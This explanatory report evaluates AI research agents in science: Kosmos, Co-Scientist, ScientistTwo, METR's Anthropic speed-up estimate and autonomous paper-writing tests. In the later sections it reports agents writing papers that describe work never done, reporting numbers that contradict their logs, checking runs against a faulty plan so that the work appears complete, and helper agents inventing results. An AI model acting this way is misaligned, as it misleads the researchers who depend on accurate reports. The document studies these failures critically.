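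A separate check tests whether the same variant influences both the protein and the heart, since two neighbouring variants can look like one. Kosmos's first attempt failed. The data stored many very small p-values as zero, so the system treated thousands of variants as the strongest one, and other errors followed. Kosmos then switched to another of the suggested methods without repairing the analysis. That method supported a shared variant, as did the human analysis.

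Kosmos then proposed a mechanism. It concluded that a variant near the end of the SOD2 gene disrupts a site where a small molecule called miR-222 binds and regulates the gene. The researchers checked and found that the variant didn't overlap with any predicted binding site for miR-222. Because miR-222 does seem to regulate SOD2, the general idea could still be right, but the specific claim had no support.

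The agreement with the human team is strong evidence that Kosmos ran the main analysis correctly, but weaker evidence that SOD2 protects the heart, because both analyses used the same data and method and would share any flaw in them. For instance, the scan measurement also rises when the heart muscle is swollen with fluid. Laboratory experiments were under way when the paper appeared. Kosmos was also not alone in finding SOD2, since an earlier study had reported the correlation and the human team was preparing its own causal analysis.

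#### A score that partly confirms itself

In another of the findings counted as new, Kosmos had more freedom. It received a table of gene variants that affect the risk of type 2 diabetes and had to propose how some of them protect people. To rank the candidates, it invented a score:

score = P × (1 + C + E)

The score is P × (1 + C + E), where P is the probability that the variant causes the effect, C counts how many of three kinds of data agree with it, and E adds up to two points for evidence that the variant affects the binding of a regulatory protein. One variant reached the maximum score of 6. Kosmos concluded that this variant protects people by changing the activity of a nearby gene, SSR1.

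To support the score, Kosmos found that laboratory binding data validated the top fifth of variants 3.3 times as often as the bottom fifth. But one of the points in E comes from such data, so at least part of this pattern is built in. A separate database gives some outside support for SSR1, linking its activity, but not that of other nearby genes, to diabetes risk. Still, the top-scoring variant also alters the make-up of a protein, which could explain its benefit instead.

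### Anthropic's CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. People supplied the goal and the databases. The agents found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme, not an entirely new sequence, and Anthropic says nobody had described this pattern before, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026).

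Some biologists thought the comparison with CRISPR was overblown. A widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, argued that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often easier than working out what such a system does and whether anyone can use it. As of early October, the function of the system the agents found was still unknown. The agents had usefully narrowed a huge search to something worth studying, but any importance comparable to CRISPR's was still mostly hypothetical.

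There was also a dispute over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

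If Anthropic is right, Claude did not learn of the pattern from the Copenhagen team's conversations. Mestre's own explanation could still be right, because staff who know a field well can steer a search towards a promising family of enzymes without having seen anyone's private work. The prompts and the full trace of the run would help to settle how much guidance Claude received. The two groups may also have searched similar databases and found the same thing independently, which happens often in science.

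In the Imperial case, a match with unpublished work counted in the system's favour, because the researchers had set up the test and knew what they had given it. Here the match was found afterwards and counted against the claim of a first discovery. If anything, the match makes the pattern more credible, because two groups noticed it.

### A-Lab and the materials that weren't new

Disputes like this predate the current systems. A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix and heat powders to make materials that calculations predict should exist, and its software identifies the products from how they scatter X-rays. In 2023, its team reported making about 40 new materials, with help from predictions by Google's GNoME system. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, analysed the results in 2024 and concluded that none of the materials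 was new, as Kowatek recounts.

Much of the problem was identifying the products. The calculations assumed that each type of atom occupies its own fixed positions in a crystal. In many real materials, different atoms share the same positions at random. These disordered materials can produce X-ray patterns very similar to those of ordered ones, so software searching for a predicted new material can mistake a known, disordered material for it.

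A-Lab's robots had made real materials, so the laboratory test alone could not have exposed the mistake. Finding it took specialists who knew which materials already existed and how to read the X-ray data closely. An experiment is an external check only if a person or program interprets it correctly, and automating the interpretation can reintroduce the errors the experiment should catch.

### Successes without a count of failures

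A confirmed result shows that a system can produce a good idea, but estimating how often it does so also requires knowing how many ideas failed. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), Google developed Co-Scientist with researchers from more than 100 institutions, but the announcement does not give the number of projects that failed. The *Nature* paper used 203 research goals to track the system's ratings and compared the system's output with laboratory results on three problems.

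Suppose each of 100 teams tries one question, and the system's top answer has only a 3% chance of being right. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and the expected number is three. Three striking stories could therefore come from a system that is wrong 97% of the time. They could also come from one that is right most of the time and that people have tested on only a few questions. The stories alone can't distinguish between these systems, though a researcher deciding whether to spend a year on a top-ranked idea would want to know which one produced it.

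The builders report that some of the drugs they tested failed. One of the three drugs in the second leukaemia experiment worked, as did drugs against two of the three liver targets. But experts had picked the leukaemia drugs from longer lists, so the success rate for those drugs reflects the experts' choices as well as the system's. Both rates also cover only the problems that the builders chose to publish.

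In a better test, researchers would fix the questions in advance, mix the system's proposals with experts' proposals, and send them all to a laboratory that doesn't know which are which. The laboratory would report every result. Peltz's comparison was a small version of this, with five targets. If 40% of the system's proposals worked and 20% of the experts' did, researchers would need about 80 proposals from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

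## How much time is saved once checking is counted?

Research agents can save people time, but the most impressive figures describe how much work an agent did, not how much time people saved. A fair estimate of the saving would subtract the hours people spend preparing data, checking results and repairing mistakes, and few studies have measured all of those hours. In most sciences, the saving also shrinks when the next step is a slow experiment.

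### Months of research in one run

Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, estimate that one run does about 4.1 months of an expert's work. They assume that an expert reads a paper in 15 minutes, completes a data analysis in two hours and works 174 hours a month. An average run covers 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, so the sum is

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 707 / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

This estimate is the time a person would take to do all the agent's work, but an expert would probably not do all of it to answer the question. Someone who knew the field might read 100 papers and run 30 analyses, which would take 85 hours at the same rates, or about half a month. A Kosmos finding typically draws on only eight or nine of the run's roughly 200 rollouts, so a large part of the work may never reach a report. The estimate could also be too low, since a hard analysis can take a person far longer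 than two hours.

Mitchener and colleagues also asked the academic groups they were working with how long they would have needed to produce the findings of a 20-cycle run. The seven answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. This is a better question because it concerns findings rather than workload. But the answers are judgments by the builders' collaborators, who had already seen the results, and nobody timed a team doing the same work without Kosmos. Neither estimate subtracts the time people spent preparing the data or checking the reports.

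How much checking is needed depends on how often the reports are wrong. Kosmos's builders took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to test each one. The experts ran their own analyses or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The last column gives counts derived from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
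|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis (interpreting results) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

That comes to about seven wrong statements per report, and the reader doesn't know which ones they are. Statements that explain what the results mean are the least accurate, and they matter most to someone deciding what to do next. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

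At the rates Kosmos's builders use, redoing 55 analyses and reading 28 papers would take 117 hours, or two-thirds of a month, not counting time spent checking the interpretations. Checking Kosmos's notebooks instead of redoing the analyses from scratch could be faster. If the run replaced four months of work, even the slower method would leave most of the time saved, but if it replaced the half-month that a well-informed expert might have needed, that method would take more time than the run saved.

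### What to subtract

The calculation for any agent is

net saving = human time avoided − set-up − checking − expected rework

Human time avoided is the time people would have needed to reach the same usable result without the agent. Set-up includes writing the prompt and cleaning the data, and checking is the time people spend deciding what to trust. Expected rework is the chance that a mistake gets past the check, multiplied by the time needed to fix it. If a wrong minimum-wage estimate has a 10% chance of reaching the final paper and would take 60 hours to correct, it adds six hours of expected rework.

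The median saving of 41 minutes per study in data extraction is one of the few figures that already include checking time, because a person verified what Claude extracted. Checking takes up much more of the total time when an agent produces many candidates and only a few are good.

One example is the screening of 700 Erdős problems that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, which a Google team ran with a system based on its Gemini model and published in early 2026. Of the 200 candidate solutions graded, 63 were correct, but only 13 of those were meaningful, since a proof can be valid and still answer an easier question than the one Erdős intended. The other 187 gradings, or 94%, were spent on candidates that were wrong or not meaningful.

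According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), five of the 13 seemed to be new, and someone had already published the other eight. The count therefore mixes proofs with literature search, and the list included problems marked as open only because the database was out of date, so 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proving open problems.

Suppose a mathematician would have needed 100 hours for each of the five new solutions and five hours to find each of the eight old ones. The screening then avoided 540 hours of work. Suppose also that set-up took 40 hours, each grading took two hours, and later corrections took 50. The net saving is

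540 − 40 − (200 × 2) − 50 = 50 hours

If each grading took three hours instead, the project would lose 150 hours. The times here are invented, but the counts are real. The checking time per good result is the time to grade one candidate divided by the share of candidates that are good, so it rises as precision falls. With two hours per grading and 13 good candidates in 200, it is about 31 hours. That is a small amount of time for a problem that would otherwise take months, but too much for one that a librarian could settle in an afternoon.

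A proof assistant can remove most of the time spent checking. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five AI systems tried 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem and a formal check of every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. Nobody had to read its failed attempts to rule them out, and the two solutions cost at most $20,400 in computing. Mathematicians still have to understand the proofs and work out whether the ideas are useful elsewhere. Because only the newest model solved anything, its successors could have a quite different success rate.

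Outside mathematics, a large output can leave people with more checking than they have time for, as the Purdue team found with its swarms.

### What scientists report

Most of the available figures for everyday research are self-reported. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

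Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the output. The other 54% kept at least three-quarters of the time they saved. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps 5.25. Checking time should not be subtracted if respondents had already allowed for it when they estimated their hours.

So checking reduces the reported saving but, for most people, doesn't eliminate it. But the survey covers every kind of AI, including chat assistants and specialized models for tasks such as predicting protein structures. Checking a paragraph from an assistant is much quicker than checking an agent's twelve-hour run, so the result can't be applied to research agents. Google also sells one of the products in question, and all the figures depend on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

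Usage records avoid some of these problems. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. The records leave out any checking done elsewhere, such as opening a cited paper. When a scientist didn't follow up, the answer may have been right, or the scientist may simply have accepted it.

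In the same study, 98% of survey respondents predicted that AI would speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for the product.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build without AI, but if it isn't important to the project, the researcher has gained little of value.

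The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but questions about the value of the work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these questions asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, which is close to the human time avoided in the net-saving formula. The gap suggests that people use some of their extra speed to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A study that counts the full time a human would have needed for those tasks will overstate the saving.

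Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who find AI useful may be more willing to fill in a long survey about it. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

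METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that experiment. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

AI companies have used similar surveys of their own staff as evidence about how fast AI research is moving. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's size and to the framing and level of detail of its questions. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

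### A measured speed-up at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether research results arrive sooner. Unlike surveys, this automatically counts time lost to checking and rework, because that time delays the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed attempt so far, concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

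Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The main public evidence of faster improvement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

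Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9 times the old rate, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so people were still doing or directing much of that work.

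Outsiders can't check the central conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to list what was missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

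A committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic about this. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the missing material. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without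 that conflict reviewed the person's work.

A speed-up of about two, even after checking is counted, is strong evidence that AI can accelerate research in at least one setting. But the setting is favourable, because the experiments are computer programs, software can score many of the results, and the company has far more computing power than a university department. A biology laboratory using the same models would still have to wait for its cells to grow. METR itself is also unsure how closely the index follows ability in the wider world.

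### Steps that AI does not shorten

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole project when only part of it gets faster. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project. Making these steps 100 times faster gives

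S = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05/100) ≈ 1.05

so a two-year project finishes about five weeks early. If people then need those five weeks to check the hypotheses, the project takes as long as before.

Blekhman lists several slow steps in biomedical research, including 12 to 18 months to get a grant, many months to breed mice with the right genes, and years to recruit patients. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a sign of the same problem. Google DeepMind agrees that agents have made it easy to generate ideas but not much easier to test them, and that laboratory work limits the speed of research in much of science.

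Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has reached the slowest of these steps. In September 2026, the company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, had begun. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. A faster model can't shorten that wait much, because doctors have to find enough patients, treat them long enough to see whether their lungs do better than those of untreated patients, and watch for side effects. Regulators then have to review the results.

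Suppose a drug normally takes 12 years to develop, four of them before the first trial in people. If AI cuts those four years to one, the total falls to nine years, a 1.33-fold speed-up. If AI eliminated all four years, the total would still be eight years, a 1.5-fold speed-up.

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a different work from the Google survey, cites the economist Charles Jones's estimate that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when p is one-third and s is infinite.

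Paperwork also limits the gain. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites an estimate by Mike Lauer, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health, that American scientists spend roughly 45% of their time on administration. If AI made everything else instantaneous, they would get through their work only 2.2 times as fast. AI can draft grant applications and fill in forms, so it may reduce that time too.

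Amdahl's law assumes that the project has the same steps with AI as without it. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument for a small effect, because a better hypothesis can make a whole experiment unnecessary. Suppose one drug in ten succeeds in trials, and AI helps companies choose candidates so that two in ten do. Each trial takes as long as before, but companies need to test an average of five candidates for each success instead of ten.

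Agrawal and colleagues build this possibility into their model of science. They write a research team's productivity as

ω = α × β × γ × δ

where the four terms stand for how productive the team is at generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Doubling any one of the terms doubles the result, even if testing is no faster, because each test now has a better idea behind it. A weak stage still holds the others back. If agents double the quality of ideas but a flood of candidates halves the productivity of testing, the two effects cancel out.

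The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether agents make slow experiments more likely to succeed or only produce more candidates of the same quality. If they only produce more, the backlog grows and discovery doesn't speed up. The missing failure counts from systems such as Co-Scientist and the eventual success rate of drugs like rentosertib would help settle this.

Institutions can also shorten the slow steps. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own facility for mouse experiments, got protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits these changes, rather than the AI, for the speed. The changes show that some delays come from how people organize research, and that faster design gives a company a reason to remove them. But a laboratory can't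 remove the delay when a disease takes years to develop.

### Output across whole fields

If AI were speeding up science broadly, the effect might show in what scientists publish. James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues looked for it in 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that the team used a language model to identify almost 310,000 papers whose authors had used AI.

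Researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. They also became project leaders nearly a year and a half earlier. But in a sample of 10,000 papers, half of which used AI, the papers that used AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics than the rest and clustered more tightly around particular problems.

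The threefold difference in papers published probably overstates AI's effect. Researchers with more money, more data or larger teams may be more likely to adopt AI, and they would publish more papers anyway. Most of the period also predates language models, so the comparison mainly concerns older methods, such as programs that classify images, and includes very little work by research agents. Blekhman adds that AI makes it easier to produce papers but not knowledge. A team that splits one result into three papers triples its output without adding to what is known.

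Evans and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data. This would help individual scientists publish sooner, but fewer people would work on less-studied questions. A fall of 5% is small, but the scientists in Google's survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions. In minimum wage research, this tilt could mean many more studies of countries with good payroll records and few of places where much employment is informal. AI could save researchers a great deal of time on such studies without filling the main gaps in the evidence.

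A randomized experiment would separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't, and for a few months economists thought they had one. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for finding new materials, in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

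The author had been a doctoral student at MIT. In May 2025, the university announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for it to be withdrawn. The 44% figure is therefore not reliable evidence.

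## Can agents carry a project from question to paper unaided?

Several agent systems now go from a stated problem to a finished paper without help. The paper is most likely to be good when a program can score the result or check the proof. When scientists have set open questions and graded the answers by their own standards, agents have produced papers that look finished but don't meet those standards.

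### Fifteen problems set by scientists

In the largest test, reported in *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, possible to do entirely on a computer, and worth publishing if done well. One was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another was to develop a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs an unknown function faster than existing methods.

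Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification of every condition the follow-up had to meet. It had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, eight high-end GPUs. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. The 135 submissions took about 1,943 hours in total, or 14 hours each on average.

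An AI judge then graded each submission on integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Integrity meant that the work contained no fabricated or unverifiable claims, so every number in the paper had to match a log. Completeness meant that the paper, code and records were all there. Sufficiency meant that the work met the scientist's conditions for success. Each criterion had its own checklist, and a submission had to pass every item on all three.

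No agent carried a project from question to paper unaided in any of the 135 submissions, and 114 of them failed the integrity test. Only three agents had papers that passed: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. None of the submissions was sufficient, and only one, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete.

The most common integrity failure was a paper that didn't match its own code, which happened in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 described work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, was much more reliable than average. None of its papers contradicted their code or recorded evidence, and one described work it hadn't done.

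Lee and colleagues also read the traces of 64 submissions to see how the agents went wrong. In 58, an agent accepted a weak check of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, but had it check against the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

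In 34 of the traces, an agent identified a requirement it had missed but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying another approach. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested whether its method for modelling materials transferred to three other materials, found that it did worse than the existing method on all three, and went on to write the paper. The scientist had asked for a better method, and no deadline kept the agent from trying again, though reporting a failed method is honest and can be useful.

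Longer runs didn't seem to produce better work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours and passed 52% of the items on completeness and sufficiency, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran for a median of 2.9 hours and passed 75%. Lee and colleagues also found no clear relationship between run length and quality when they compared runs by the same agent.

### How much the grading rule matters

A score of zero out of 135 partly reflects the rule that a submission must pass every item. If an agent passes each of n items with probability p, and the items are independent, its chance of passing all of them is

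pⁿ

GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the items on completeness and sufficiency. If a problem had 20 such items, the chance of passing them all would be 0.836²⁰, or about 3%, and 15 attempts would produce fewer than one full pass on average. An agent that passed 95% of the items would still miss at least one about two times in three. Failures tend to cluster in real submissions, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that an agent can do fairly good work and still score zero.

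Under a looser rule, which required 90% of the items on a list, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed integrity on 13 of its 15 papers, completeness on eight and sufficiency on four. Lee and colleagues report these results separately, so the number of papers that passed all three tests is unknown, but it is at most four.

The strict rule is easier to defend for integrity than for completeness, because one invented experiment can ruin an otherwise sound paper. Some 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a time-stamped plan written before the evaluation or a separate log for each random seed. Many human papers would probably fail this test too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. No human researchers attempted the 15 problems, so nobody knows how they would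 have scored.

The scientists described each direction in a few sentences and added their constraints, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the specification and grading lists from this. The scientists then made 112 edits, or seven to eight per problem. Some items on the lists may therefore reflect the model's standard for a thorough paper more than the scientist's.

Besides the paperwork problems, the judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation, and 120 didn't follow the required method or protocol.

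### GPT-6 Astra as the judge

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring agent. It graded each submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the grades were passes. Lee and colleagues checked the judge in two ways.

The researchers first compared the judge's assessments with the scientists'. Each original paper's author read three anonymous follow-ups, one each from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and listed their faults. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. They also named 133 major weaknesses of the kind a journal reviewer might raise. The grading lists covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. On scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%.

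This is good evidence that the judge finds the faults that experts find. But the comparison started from criticisms, so a judge that failed everything would also have done well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge rejects good work. It also can't show whether the judge was lenient with its own papers, because none of the papers came from GPT-6 Astra.

The second check measured how consistently each model judged the same submission. GPT-6 Astra graded 52 submissions four times each and reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Having Opus 5.5 or the scientists grade the 11 Astra papers that passed would be a more useful check on the headline result.

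### Six days on two open questions

Expert grading leaves less room for this doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

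One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit and full access to the web. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

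The experts gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who graded the first, thought the methods looked chosen after the fact and that the agent had hand-picked its main examples. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after it had tried a few signals from inside the model and found that they didn't work.

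The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both experts also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The detection agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after tests on small or artificial datasets. It spent the 110 hours left before the original deadline on a paper arguing for the negative result. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

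The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. A reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better data or a different experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection project with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own harness. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The researchers report the same kinds of failure as before but give no expert score for this paper.

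Two questions are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report failure instead. Still, scores of 1 and 2, given with high confidence, are hard to attribute to bias alone. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that others can judge them.

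Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented results in its final papers. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' test, in which all 15 of the model's papers failed on integrity. But Kirgis and colleagues looked only for deception that made a conclusion look stronger, while Lee and colleagues also counted any mismatch between paper and code. The harness probably helped too, because it instructed the main agent to double-check its helpers. The main agent caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result.

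### When a program can compute the score

Google's ScientistTwo also used Opus 4.8, for its coding and experiments, and did much better. Pfister reports that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning papers from leading conferences. In a sample of 33 projects, each took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average.

ScientistTwo starts with a published paper, working code and a set of benchmarks. It lists the method's weaknesses, proposes changes and tests them on part of the benchmark data. It drops ideas that do badly and runs the promising ones on the full benchmarks. After it finds an improvement, it removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which matter. It then drafts a paper and runs further experiments to answer an AI reviewer's objections.

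The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. The system also revises an idea until it beats the published score, then reports its result on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from picking the version that happened to suit those data. Human researchers often do this too, but a system that can try many more versions has more chances to benefit from luck.

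Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers written by humans. On a scale where 3 means equal, they gave ScientistTwo's papers 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. This is the best evidence for the system, but it covers only projects that succeeded, because five of the 38 problems produced nothing to review.

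An AI reviewer that the system had not used during development was less favourable. It accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers and about 88% of the 107 human papers that the system had started from (combining Pfister's separate results for the three conferences). ScientistTwo's papers did about as well as the ordinary accepted papers and worse than those the conferences had singled out as especially good.

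ScientistTwo's builders also found a way to correct papers that don't match their code, the most common integrity failure in Lee and colleagues' test. In an audit of 50 of the system's papers, only 39 had method descriptions that matched the code. They added a step in which one agent compares the paper with the code and another corrects the paper. All 49 remaining papers then passed (an earlier filter had removed one for breaking the rules of its task). This step makes the description accurate, but it can't show that the code was the right way to test the idea.

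Other systems have had similar results. *SplatLab* (2026) describes agents that write papers on a technique for building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Human reviewers gave the agents' five best papers an average score of 3.5 out of 6, which is borderline, and gave five published papers an average of 4.1.

A conference acceptance is weaker evidence than it may appear. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewers also disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. People may also have done part of the work. Ha reports that a paper made with The Agentic Scientist got into a 2026 conference on artificial life, but only after people had checked it thoroughly and edited it.

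### Theorems from the Purdue swarms

The Purdue team's swarms of agents worked mainly on mathematics and theory, and had much more freedom. Gusev and Bernal Neira named a topic or a whole field, had the agents collect papers, and told them to make progress and not stop. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The team paid for four subscriptions at $200 a month each. At metered prices, its usage in the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

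Of the 45 potential papers, 22 are complete drafts, nine appear together in one long summary, and 14 exist only as notes. Most make modest advances, such as replacing a general bound with an exact one. The agents claim larger results in a few, including a disproof of a published conjecture in optimization. They also proved the main result of that disproof in Lean. In chemistry, where progress required a laboratory, the agents produced eight research proposals and no experimental results.

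Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. How much that says about the rest depends on how much they checked, which they don't specify. If they had picked n drafts at random and found no serious errors, the highest error rate still consistent with that at 95% confidence would be

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 45% for five drafts and 26% for ten. The true rate could be far lower, but a few clean drafts can't show that. Gusev and Bernal Neira had also not yet confirmed that the statements proved in Lean match the claims in the drafts.

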